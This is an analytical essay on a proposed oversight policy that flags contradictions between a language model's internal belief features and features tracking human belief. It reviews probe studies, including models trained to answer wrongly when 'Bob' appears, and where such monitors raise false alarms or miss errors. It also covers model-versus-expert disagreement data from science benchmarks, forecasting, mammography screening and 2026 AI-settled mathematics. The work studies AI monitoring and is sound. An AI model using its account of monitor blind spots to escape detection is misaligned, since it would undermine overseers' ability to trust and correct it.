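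Trusted labels would quickly eliminate a candidate like that, because it is right only about half the time. In a more worrying experiment by the same team, the task was to say what kind of thing a text described, such as a company or an animal, and the prompt included the views of Alice, an anti-capitalist who is always wrong about companies and right about everything else. About half of the probes learned Alice's answers instead of the correct ones. A probe that tracks Alice fits every trusted label that isn't about a company, so if the labels include no companies, they won't eliminate it. It then contradicts M on every question about a company. All those flags would be false alarms, because no informed human shares Alice's mistake.

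Farquhar and colleagues expect more capable models to represent a great many such viewpoints, including those of other AI systems. A model might even represent an agent that resembles itself but is wrong about exactly the point in question. There is still little evidence for this. When the team looked for probes that had learned the mistaken beliefs associated with a political stance, most of those it found were inconsistent and inaccurate.

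Canavan and colleagues have since tested whether such failures occur with less artificial distractions and a wider range of methods. They used the 8-billion and 70-billion parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an openly available language model. The methods included CCS, several ways of prompting, probes trained on easy labeled questions, and ensembles of up to 256 probes.

One task was to pick which of two solutions to a school mathematics problem was correct. The accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Adding punctuation to one solution mostly changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense mostly changed it by less than 2. The researchers suspect that the methods find whatever is most prominent to the model, and that a character's opinion is more prominent than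 punctuation.

The bias toward political leaning described earlier, on statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, fits this explanation. Every method tracked leaning when the prompt asked about it, and only one kind of ensemble stopped when the prompt asked about factual correctness. On comments from a news site, even when the prompt asked only about sexual explicitness, nearly all methods tracked toxicity about as well or better.

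A distraction like this can raise false alarms if only some of the candidates track it, because they then disagree with the others. If all of them track it, they agree on the wrong answer and raise no flag. The second failure may be more common, since most of the methods picked up the same cues.

Candidates may also get worse when the questions used to find them are one-sided. Canavan and colleagues trained probes on sequences of computer commands, of which either 99% or 100% were safe, and then tested whether the probes ranked safe sequences above malicious ones. All but one of the methods ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one at most 75% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The exception, a probe trained on labeled comparisons of numbers, reached 87% on the larger model but 67% on the smaller one. Overseers who search for candidates in everyday traffic, where almost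 everything is harmless, would face much the same problem.

### Flags where the model knows nothing

Ideally, a question that neither the model nor humans can answer would raise no flag. The test with mathematics and political values suggests that in practice it would. Canavan and colleagues wanted a method's scores to vary widely on the mathematics, which has right and wrong answers, and hardly at all on claims about values. They measured how much of the total variation came from the mathematics. A method that was equally confident on both would score 50%, and every label-free or easy-to-hard method scored below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well. Mixing two such different kinds of statement is unrealistic, as the researchers point out, so the exact figure may not carry over to frontier questions.

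If it carries over even roughly, there could be many extra flags. The invented frontier set has 250 open questions to which neither humans nor the model know the answer. If two candidates give confident but unrelated verdicts on these questions, they contradict each other on about half, which adds about 125 flags to the 120 contradiction flags from real differences between M and H.

Abstaining on these false alarms withholds no knowledge, because the model had none on these questions. The other 125 questions are more worrying, because the two candidates agree by chance and the policy returns a guess as if it were a shared conclusion. Adding candidates would help, because eight candidates with unrelated verdicts would all agree on only about 2 of the 250 questions. But candidates with a common bias, such as a political leaning, would agree much more often.

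*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) found that when a model's answers disagreed with a probe of its activations, one of the two was usually uncertain. If the same is true of two internal candidates, a contradiction flag with a neutral band around 50% would avoid many of the false alarms that a confidence-gap flag would raise. The analogy is loose, since the policy compares features inside the model with one another and ignores the model's answers. The neutral band would also help only if uncertain candidates gave readings near 50%, and the results on political values suggest that they often don't.

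### A test with a known second opinion

In most of these experiments, nobody knows how many viewpoints the model represents, so it is hard to tell a false alarm from a real difference. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2024) removed this uncertainty in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They built twelve datasets and trained models on them to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Such a model has to represent both the correct answer and what Bob would say, much as a more capable model might represent both M and H.

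Linear probes could usually recover the correct answer even when the model gave Bob's. This also worked on problems harder than those used to train the probes, the kind of generalization that frontier questions require. This gives some support to the claim that M can survive alongside a competing viewpoint. However, the researchers had themselves trained the correct answers into the models, and Bob's mistakes follow a rule. A model that had discovered something unknown to humans might store it less neatly.

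The same researchers found that standard anomaly detectors could detect when a model had stopped tracking the truth, without labeled examples of such failures. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose returned to the approach in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, a 2025 workshop paper listed by ML Anthology. An anomaly detector flags unusual activations, so it doesn't need a list of candidate truth features. On frontier questions this could cause false alarms, because a question unlike any in training may produce unusual activations even when the model answers it correctly.

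Researchers could also use quirky models to count false alarms directly. They know which questions Bob gets wrong, so they know exactly where a perfect M and a perfect "Bob" candidate would disagree. They could run a label-free search, keep every candidate that fits a set of trusted labels, and count the flags on the questions where the two perfect candidates would agree.

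## How often do models and experts disagree where the answer is known, and who is right?

Several studies have compared a model's answers with people's on questions that were later settled. They give rough values for the disagreement rate $d$ and for its two parts, $b$ (only the model is right) and $c$ (only the human is right).

These studies compare what a model writes with what people write, whereas M and H are features inside the model. A model that runs code and searches the web for an hour can reach an answer that its activations did not contain when it first read the question. H should leave out an individual's occasional slips, and its errors probably coincide with M's more often than a person's would. Individual slips and unrelated errors both add disagreements, so the rates below probably overstate how often M and H would contradict each other on the same questions.

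### An expert-level science test

GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) reports that Astra scored 96.0% and five other leading models scored between 92.6% and 95.3%. Reported human scores vary more. Inside Job's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a page that tracks scores on the test, gives 69.7% for experts with PhD-level knowledge. CodeSOTA, a similar site, gives about 65% for specialists in their own field and 34% for experts from other fields.

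The limits on $d$ derived earlier assume yes/no questions, where two wrong answers must agree. Each GPQA question has four options, so the model and the expert can disagree without either being right. If $w$ is the share of questions on which this happens, then $d = b + c + w$. The lower limit is still the accuracy gap, because $w$ cannot be negative. The upper limit also stays the same as long as the two accuracies add up to at least 100%, because the model and the expert must then both be right on at least $a_M + a_H - 1$ of the questions, which leaves at most $2 - a_M - a_H$ for disagreement.

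| Who answers for the humans | Accuracy | Disagreement with Astra | Share of disagreements on which Astra is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts from other fields | 34% | 62% to 70% | 94% to 100% |
| Specialists in their own field | 65% | 31% to 39% | 89% to 100% |
| Experts with PhD-level knowledge | 69.7% | 26% to 34% | 87% to 100% |
| The two experts who checked each question | 100% | 4% | 0% |

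If errors were independent and wrong answers were spread evenly over the three wrong options, the third row would come to about 33%.

The last row follows from how the test was built. A question entered the Diamond set only if both experts who checked it chose the answer in the key. Astra disagrees with those experts on 4% of the questions and is, by definition, wrong on all of them. The 69.7% must therefore come from other people, who had less time, less luck or less suitable training.

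The careful checkers resemble the *well-informed* human behind H more than a typical expert sitting the test does. An H modelled on them would rarely contradict M on GPQA, and nearly every contradiction would come from a mistake by the model or an error in the answer key. On this test, individual specialists miss about a third of the hard questions in their own subject, while a leading model misses very few of them. The test cannot show how often whole fields are wrong, because the selection removed any question on which the experts shared a mistake.

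### When the answer key is wrong

On harder problems, the answer key becomes doubtful. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists across theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and most other physicists much longer. One adapts a published calculation about black holes from five dimensions to four, which took the original paper's author about a day. Every problem has a definite answer that is hard to guess. The agents worked without human hints but could search the web and run code.

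Astra's final score was 49 out of 50. It first appeared lower because Astra's answers to several problems, besides the one it missed, did not match the contributors' solutions. When the contributors rechecked their work, they found subtle errors, and every corrected solution agreed with Astra. If "several" means three to six, Astra and the contributors originally disagreed on 8% to 14% of the problems, and Astra was right on between three quarters and six sevenths of those.

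The one remaining failure is a poor example of a human knowing better. The problem gives a curve and asks for an equation that produces it. None of the five agents solved it, but the intended solution relies on a loose reading of the question.

The experts looked again because Astra appeared to have made mistakes. If a contributor and Astra had made the same error, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check. So the comparison measures $b$ and $c$ but not the share on which both are wrong.

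The split depends heavily on the model. With web access, the open-weight models DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM 5.3 solved 27 and 21 of the problems. GLM's answer differed from the corrected solution 29 times, and the physicists were right each time. Without web access, Astra solved only 46 problems and wrongly rejected two others as impossible. Each agent attempted each problem once per condition, so differences of a few problems may be luck.

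Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) checked answer keys on a larger scale in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* They asked physicists to audit six physics tests, using answers from GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that preceded Astra. On four of the tests, the physicists examined every question on which the test's grading had rejected all of the model's attempts. One of the four was HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions written by experts.

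| | HLE-Physics | The other three tests | All four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions put to the model | 202 | 300 | 502 |
| Rejected answers | 98 | 152 | 250 |
| Defective question or key | 86 | 57 | 143 |
| Correct answer that the grader misjudged | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Model error | 8 | 4 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 rejections, or 5%, turned out to be the model's fault, but the other 238 were not all cases where the model was right and the humans wrong. The 95 answers that the grading program misjudged involved no disagreement. In one case, the model gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, the key gave it as $\sqrt{6}P/18$, and the program failed to recognise that these are equal. Comparing true/false verdicts from two internal features would not have this problem.

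Some of the 143 defective items have answer keys that are clearly wrong, and others have no single right answer. In one HLE-Physics question about the angles between stars, an arithmetic error in the key turned $2-\sqrt{2}$ into $-\sqrt{2}$, although the question asks for a ratio that can't be negative. A question from another of the six tests asks for the energy of a magnetic system without specifying a convention that changes the result by a factor of four. Another asks how long an electron was in flight but gives no distance or timing data. The key gives 33 nanoseconds, while the model answered that the time couldn't be determined.

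Few of these defects correspond to a contradiction between M and H. No well-informed physicist believes that the ratio is $-\sqrt{2}$, so H should not reproduce that error. A closer case is a question about whether a weakly damped particle can sometimes return to its resting position sooner than a critically damped one. The answer key has "no", and the model answered "yes". The auditor judged the model correct, because critical damping gives the fastest return only among motions that don't overshoot. Students often learn the claim without that qualification, so a feature for human belief might well contain the unqualified version.

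Ansari and colleagues chose questions for the audit in a way that makes the model look better than it was. On HLE-Physics, the model had up to five attempts at each question, and a single accepted answer kept the question out of the audit, so the auditors never saw questions that the model got right only sometimes. On the 116 questions left after the defective ones were removed, the model's average score for a single attempt was 78.7%, so it still failed about one time in five.

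The auditors' verdicts were also less certain than they appear in the table. Two people independently reviewed 196 of the 250 questions. They chose different categories for 56 of them, and a third review settled those disagreements. In 22 of the 56, the reviewers disagreed about whether the model had made an error. They had also seen a preliminary review written by an AI system, which may have made some of them more likely to side with the model.

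CMT-Benchmark has the most useful design of these tests. Experts in condensed matter theory checked all 50 questions, whatever the model had answered, and were asked to outline their own approach before reading the official solution. They found defects in 30 questions, repaired 29 and dropped one. The model's answers failed to match the key on 39% of attempts before the repairs and 13% afterwards, with the same grading method. So about two thirds of the apparent disagreement disappeared once experts had corrected the questions and the key. Some of that drop came from clearer questions, so two thirds probably overestimates how often the model had been right and the human wrong.

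The problem extends beyond physics. Ansari and colleagues cite a 2025 audit by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were likely wrong. An overseer who uses expert-written answers as trusted labels should expect some of them to be wrong, and each wrong label counts against M when M is right.

### Forecasts that events have settled

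Forecasting avoids the problem of faulty answer keys because the outcome shows whose forecast was better. From January to April 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus put the same 99 questions to ten professional forecasters and to the ten bots with the best record on other questions. The bots are programs, mostly built around language models, that gather news and submit a probability. On yes/no questions, each team's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

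Metaculus compares the teams with a head-to-head score. If $p_{\text{bots}}$ and $p_{\text{pros}}$ are the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened, the score for a yes/no question is

$$100\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{bots}}}{p_{\text{pros}}}$$

A score of 0 means that the bots and the professionals gave the outcome the same probability, and a negative score favors the professionals. The bots averaged −1.25 in that tournament, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37, which is not distinguishable from a tie. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that they averaged −0.26 in the next one, which is also not distinguishable from a tie.

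An average near zero could mean that the teams always agreed, or that they had large disagreements that cancelled out. We can roughly estimate which it was from the width of the confidence interval, which with 99 questions implies that scores on single questions had a standard deviation of about 18 points. A score of 18 means that one team gave the actual outcome about a fifth more probability than the other did, such as 60% compared with 50%.

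The same figures limit the number of strong contradictions. If one team says at least 70% and the other at most 30%, the score is at least $100\ln(7/3)$, or about 85 points, in one direction or the other, however the question resolves. The squared scores on all 99 questions add up to about 32,400, and each such contradiction contributes at least about 7,200, so there were at most four. By the same calculation, there was at most one question on which one team said at least 80% and the other at most 20%.

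Mild disagreements could have been far more common. A split of 55% to 45% separates the two scores by only 20 points, so the spread of scores is compatible with such a split on all 63 yes/no questions. A contradiction flag that only checks which side of 50% each forecast falls on might have fired on none or all of them. With a neutral band from 30% to 70%, it would have fired on at most 6%.

In the summer, the teams' average scores were closer than in the spring, but the teams probably disagreed more on individual questions. The gap of 0.26 points, with a reported p-value of 0.935, implies nearly twice as much uncertainty in the average as in the spring. If the teams again shared about 100 questions, the standard deviation was about 32 points, roughly the score difference between forecasts of 55% and 40%, and there could have been up to about 14 strong contradictions.

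When the teams did differ, they were about equally good. The comparison is meaningful only across many questions, because something with a 30% chance still happens fairly often. The balance has also shifted so quickly that an estimate of who is right from mid-2025 would have been out of date within a year. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots averaged −20, meaning they typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the professionals did. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar catching up on a second benchmark.

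The choice of bots also matters. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 bots averaged −12, much worse than the ten best. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

### Alerts in breast cancer screening

Breast cancer screening is an everyday example of a disagreement flag. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 12 sites in Germany, where two radiologists read each scan independently. If either finds something suspicious, a conference of radiologists decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. The study, called PRAIM, covered 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist used AI software.

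The software scores how suspicious each scan looks and applies two thresholds. It tagged 59% of the scans as normal, classified 1.5% as highly suspicious, and gave no verdict on the remaining 39%. If a radiologist judged a scan to be normal that the software had classified as highly suspicious, an alert appeared with the suspicious area marked, and the radiologist could change the verdict or keep it.

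| Stage | Scans | Share of all scans | Share of alerts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software classified the scan as highly suspicious | 3,959 | 1.5% | |
| Radiologist had judged it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 | 0.9% | 100% |
| Radiologist changed the verdict | 1,077 | 0.4% | 48% |
| Woman recalled for further tests | 541 | 0.2% | 24% |
| Cancer diagnosed | 204 | 0.08% | 9% |

By this count, the software was right on at least 9% of the alerts, about 14 times the rate of cancer among all the women in the group. Another 337 alerts, or 15%, led to a recall that found no cancer. The other 76% remain unresolved because the radiologist rejected the alert or the conference decided against a recall. Eisemann and colleagues note that some of the rejected alerts may have been missed cancers, which will become clear only after two to three years of follow-up.

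Of the recalls that followed an accepted alert, 38% led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 14% of all recalls in the group. However, 61 of the 204 cancers were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that does not always become invasive, so some of these women may have had treatment they did not need.

Disagreements in the opposite direction were more common. In 8,032 cases, the software tagged a scan as normal but the scan still went to a conference. The conference recalled 1,905 of these women, and 20 of them had cancer. The radiologists' suspicion was rarely confirmed, but trusting the software's "normal" tag without a human reading would have missed those 20 cancers. Counting both directions, the software and at least one radiologist disagreed on 3.9% of scans.

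Radiologists chose when to use the software, and some switched to another program for scans without a "normal" tag, so the raw counts may not represent screening as a whole. After adjusting for this, Eisemann and colleagues found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it. Recall rates were similar.

A British study had the follow-up data that PRAIM lacks. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* compared Google's software with the first radiologist to read each of 115,973 scans, and counted any cancer that appeared within 39 months. The software detected 54.1% of the cancers and the radiologists 43.7%. Among women without cancer, the software cleared 94.3% and the radiologists 95.2%.

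These figures and the reported detection rates imply that about 17 women in 1,000 had cancer, and that the two readers must have disagreed on between 1% and 12% of all scans. Per 1,000 women, the software found nearly two more cancers than the radiologists and raised about nine more false alarms. Its overall accuracy was therefore slightly lower, although most people would probably accept that trade-off. Counting only who is right more often can be misleading because it gives both kinds of error the same weight, even though a missed cancer can be fatal and a false alarm may only mean a second appointment.

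The software also detected a quarter of the interval cancers, which are cancers found between screening rounds after a scan was judged clear. This is the closest these studies come to measuring how often a model detects a human mistake. The other three quarters of those cancers would have raised no flag, because the software missed them too.

Other screening programmes send such disagreements to a panel. Eisemann and colleagues describe a study by Ng and colleagues in which AI acted as a third reader and referred scans for arbitration. The panel found additional cancers, most of them aggressive.

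The table collects the main comparisons. The GPQA, forecasting and British rows give limits calculated from published averages, and the other rows are based on counts of individual cases.

| Comparison | How often the two sides differed | Who was right when they differed | How truth was established |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond: Astra and a PhD-level expert | 26% to 34% | Astra on 87% to 100% | A key that two other experts had matched |
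| Problems of Chandra and colleagues: Astra and the contributor | 1 in 50, plus several before correction | Astra on all but one | Contributors rechecked their own solutions |
| HLE-Physics: GPT-5.6 Sol and the key | 94 of 202, after removing grading errors | Key on 8; the other 86 had a defective question or key | Review by physics PhD students |
| Metaculus, spring 2026: ten bots and ten professionals | At most 4 strong contradictions in 99 questions | About even, judged by average score | Events |
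| Eisemann and colleagues: alerts on scans judged normal | 0.9% | Software on at least 9%; 76% unresolved | Further tests after recall |
| British screening: Google's software and the first reader | 1% to 12% | Software more often when cancer was present, radiologist more often when it was not | 39 months of follow-up |

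## How often was expert belief wrong on frontier questions that AI has settled?

In all those comparisons, some human already knew the answer, or events or medical tests soon revealed it. In 2026, AI systems also settled questions that nobody could answer beforehand. Experts had published their predictions for some of these, so we can work out which would have raised a flag. Taken at face value, published opinion was wrong on four of the twelve questions below, right on five, and divided or unclear on the other three.

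In this tally, H is what experts believed just before the result, and M is the answer the AI system reached. A case counts as a contradiction if experts firmly believed the opposite of M, and as a confidence gap if they had no firm view.

### Results that experts did not expect

Multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices in the obvious way takes about $n^3$ steps. The *exponent* of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of $n$ that any method can approach. Volker Strassen lowered the known upper limit to 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had lowered it to about 2.371. The exponent cannot be below 2, because the result has $n^2$ entries, but nobody had shown that it must be above 2. IFLScience reported that most experts thought it would turn out to be 2. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) more carefully described opinions on the matter as coming down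 to "a sense of how the world should be".

The exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that OpenAI released a method that achieves 9/4 in October and a proof that no method does better in November. OpenAI formalized the exponent in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Several mathematicians have also re-proved that the exponent is at most 9/4, and *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) turns the method into an explicit algorithm.

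Experts had better evidence for two assumptions about how hard basic problems are. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three of $n$ given numbers add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about $n^2$ steps. All-pairs shortest paths (APSP) asks for the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the textbook method takes about $n^3$ steps for $n$ points. The 3SUM and APSP hypotheses held that no algorithm could lower either exponent. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026), Alman and Vassilevska Williams refuted both with an algorithm, discovered by Anthropic's model Claude, that lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995.

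Both problems can be translated into a third, which is to find the connections in a sparse network that belong to a triangle. Researchers had considered this problem one of the most reliably hard in the field. Even an ideal method for multiplying matrices seemed to give no advantage, because such methods compute every entry of the result and the triangle problem needs only a few. Claude modified an algorithm from 1982 so that it skips most of the work on unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other algebraic identities, without success.

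Claude verified the main results in Lean. *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)* (Chan, Itakura and colleagues, 2026) then presented a different 3SUM algorithm that takes about five pages to explain. The experts were clearly wrong, but a true/false verdict doesn't show how small the practical difference is. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent saves only about 1% of the steps, even ignoring the extra overhead.

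A third surprise came from quantum computing. In 2007, Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg asked whether a quantum computer could efficiently carry out any operation on $n$ quantum bits, given access to a suitable classical lookup table. OpenAI's models proved that it can. Aaronson (2026) writes in *The Mathocalypse* that most people in the field expected the opposite.

### Results that experts doubted or expected

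The Unique Games Conjecture implies that, for many optimization problems, no efficient algorithm can give even a slightly better approximation than the standard methods do (unless P = NP). OpenAI released a proof of the conjecture in October 2026, with a Lean certificate. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, never doubted it, but Aaronson reports that many of her colleagues did. An H that tracked their combined opinion should have been near 50/50.

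Some experts predicted the answer better than they predicted when it would be proved. Gasarch (2026) recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* expecting a proof by 2011 when asked in 2006, and by 2026 when asked in 2016. In January 2026, Gasarch thought it would take another 10 to 20 years.

Expert belief is harder to establish for two optimization results that OpenAI released on November 24. Sophie Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls them the field's two big open problems. The first result is an algorithm for linear programming whose number of arithmetic steps does not depend on how many digits the input numbers have. The second disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, that a short path of edges joins any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. Gil Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*,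 reports that the disproof was checked in Lean. Francisco Santos had already disproved the original, stronger Hirsch conjecture in 2010, so confidence in the weaker one was probably limited. It seems fairest to treat both questions as open beforehand.

On the remaining five questions, experts were right. OpenAI proved that L = BPL, meaning randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory, and Aaronson says this was never in serious doubt. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), Aaronson describes an AI proof of a conjecture that he and Andris Ambainis made in 2009. The proof rules out a class of quantum speedups that most researchers already did not believe in.

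Of these questions, the Riemann hypothesis, which describes how evenly the prime numbers are spread, was the one on which experts had held a view the longest. Bernhard Riemann thought it "very probable" in 1859, and most mathematicians came to agree. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to prove a generalized version in November 2026. The formal proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean.

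Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP. Loosely, it means that no small circuit of additions and multiplications can compute the permanent, a function of a matrix. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that researchers had treated the conjecture since the late 1970s as a warm-up for proving P ≠ NP, which suggests they expected it to be true.

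Physicists had likewise relied for decades on quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. OpenAI released a computer-checked proof in October. Dan Kagan-Kans (2026) reports in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* that a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November.

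### Where did the elliptic-curve seeds come from?

The twelfth question is about history. In 2000, the US standards agency NIST published a set of *elliptic curves*, mathematical objects that computers use to sign and encrypt data. Each curve depends on a number derived from a *seed*, an arbitrary string of 160 bits. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds without saying where they came from. Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that someone could in principle have chosen a seed to produce a weak curve, and that the NSA had put a backdoor into another standard, a random number generator.

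The best clue came from Jerry Solinas, the NSA employee who generated the seeds. He recalled feeding a joke phrase, something like "Jerry deserves a raise", into a *hash function*, which turns any text into a string of seemingly random bits. He had forgotten the exact wording, and he died in 2023. Schneier (2023), in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds*, passed on a remark that the story may have been common knowledge among practitioners.

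In *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty*, the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda called on password crackers that year to find the phrases. He described the inputs as "probably" English phrases that mentioned Solinas, but warned that memory is fallible and some details could be wrong.

According to *Anthropic's Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026), an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal version of Claude in October 2026 without mentioning the phrase theory. Claude found the answer in under half an hour. The NSA had used drand48, an ordinary random number generator, started from the computer's clock, rather than deriving the seeds from a phrase. The program took 20 bytes at a time from the generator and tried them as a seed until it found a valid curve.

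In *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, Valsorda (2026) checked this by writing a separate program. For example, starting the generator with the time 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997 produces the seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves. A coincidence is practically impossible because, even with 8,000 attempts for every second of 1997 and 1998, the procedure could produce fewer than $2^{40}$ of the $2^{160}$ possible seeds. The procedure also yields about as many valid seeds that NIST never published as ones it did, which remains unexplained.

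The discovery also makes a backdoor much less plausible. Researchers had described an attack that required about 70 bits of freedom in choosing the seed. Valsorda calculates that someone who could pick any second in those two years, and any of the first 16 suitable curves, would have had barely 30 bits.

Whether a flag would have fired depends on which statement the overseers entered:

| Statement | What experts believed | What Claude's answer implies | Flag |
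|---|---|---|---|
| The seeds are hashes of English phrases | Probably true | False | Contradiction, or confidence gap if experts were unsure |
| The NSA chose the seeds to weaken the curves | Almost certainly false | Almost certainly false | None |
| The seeds came from drand48 and the clock | No view, or unlikely | True | Confidence gap or contradiction |

The policy would have given the right answer to the practical question of whether to trust the curves. Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) says that most researchers already trusted them and that nobody needs to do anything differently. Abstaining on the curves' origin would have withheld the evidence for that trust, and people would have kept testing joke phrases in search of the origin.

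Cook thinks suspicion had held back adoption of the curves. The effect can't have been very large, since the curves already secured much of the web, as Valsorda pointed out when announcing the bounty. Valsorda does say that the speculation harmed confidence in sound cryptography, and now recommends the NIST curves over the main alternative, Curve25519. But signatures designed to resist quantum computers will soon replace both. Withholding the answer would therefore have done little harm in 2026. The same answer would have been more useful in 2014, when suspicion was growing after Edward Snowden's leaks about the NSA.

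### The count

| Question | Expert belief | Answer | Flag | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the matrix multiplication exponent 2? | Mostly yes | No, 9/4 | Contradiction | Lean; others re-proved the upper limit |
| Do the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses hold? | Yes | No | Contradiction | Lean; second algorithm for 3SUM |
| Can a lookup table make every quantum operation efficient? | Mostly no | Yes | Contradiction | Written proof |
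| Did the elliptic-curve seeds come from phrases? | Probably yes | No | Contradiction | Valsorda's program |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | Divided | Yes | Confidence gap | Lean |
| Is the polynomial Hirsch conjecture true? | Unclear | No | Confidence gap | Lean |
| Is there a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming? | Unclear | Yes | Confidence gap | Written proof |
| Does L = BPL? | Yes | Yes | None | Written proof |
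| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Yes | Yes | None | Lean |
| Does Yang–Mills theory exist in four dimensions? | Yes | Yes | None | Computer check; expert committee |
| Is the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture true? | Yes | Yes | None | Written proof |
| Does VP differ from VNP? | Yes | Yes | None | Two separate proofs |

The contradiction flag would have fired on 4 of the 12 questions (33%) and the confidence-gap flag on 7 (58%). In the invented frontier set, the rates were 17% and 72% for questions the model had answered. So experts had firm opinions more often on these 12 questions than in the invented set, and those opinions were more often wrong.

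The results depend on how we count:

| Change to the count | Contradiction flags | Flags with confidence gaps included |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Treat the polynomial Hirsch conjecture as widely believed | 5 of 12 (42%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| Count 3SUM and APSP separately | 5 of 13 (38%) | 8 of 13 (62%) |
| Treat every "mostly" or "probably" as near 50/50 | 1 of 12 (8%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |

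The bottom row matters most, because much of the mistaken belief was tentative. Feeling that the matrix exponent should be 2 is weaker than firmly predicting that it is. Even the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses were partly working assumptions, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams write that researchers made them to test them. A contradiction flag with a neutral band from 0.3 to 0.7 would fire if H read 0.75 on "the exponent is 2", but not if it read 0.65.

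The wording of a question can matter as much as the strength of belief. An expert might have said "probably" when asked whether the exponent is 2, but would almost certainly have said no when asked whether it is 9/4, because nobody had a reason to single out that number. For 9/4, H would then be close to 0 and M close to 1, which is a clear contradiction. Overseers should therefore expect more contradictions if they enter a model's specific new claims than if they enter the familiar yes/no version of a question.

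### Why the sample is biased

Four errors in twelve questions would be compatible with a true error rate anywhere between about 10% and 65%, even if the questions had been drawn at random. They are far from random. OpenAI released 372 results at once in October, and the questions in the tally are there because they are famous or because someone wrote about them.

It is hard to tell whether this raises or lowers the count. Surprising results attract attention, which makes experts look worse. But a problem often becomes famous because many people believe a particular answer for good reasons, which makes experts look better. Most of the 372 results concern questions that few people had an opinion about, so the confidence-gap flag would probably have fired on a larger share of them.

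Another bias is that when experts believe a problem is hard, it is easier to prove them wrong than right. One fast algorithm is enough to refute a hypothesis that no fast algorithm exists, but confirming the hypothesis requires a proof about every possible algorithm. For example, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis is roughly the claim that no method for a basic problem in logic does much better than trying every combination. The new algorithm does not refute it. If the hypothesis is true, it may stay unproved for a long time and never count in the experts' favor. The bias is not absolute, since the proofs about matrix multiplication and VP ≠ VNP both rule out whole classes of algorithms.

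The tally contains no case where the AI was wrong and the experts were right, but that follows from how results get published. In November, Aaronson noted that no AI result with a Lean certificate had needed a retraction, while several without one had. Maier describes three manuscripts in algebraic geometry that OpenAI withdrew in October after someone found a sign error. Nobody has published how often a failed check stopped a model's confident but wrong answer to an open problem. The tally therefore gives a rough idea of how often only the model is right ($b$), but not of how often only humans are ($c$). An overseer cannot use it to estimate how likely M is to be right when a new flag is raised.

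### Knowing at a glance and finding out

The tally also assumes that a probe could have read M's answer from the model's activations. A probe would probably have failed to do this on most of these questions before the model had worked on the problem.

A probe usually reads a model's activations from a single pass over a statement. Each word goes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much the model can work out in that pass. To solve a hard problem, a model writes out many intermediate steps, runs programs and builds on the results. A model could not have held a proof of 17.4 million lines in its activations when it first read the Riemann hypothesis.

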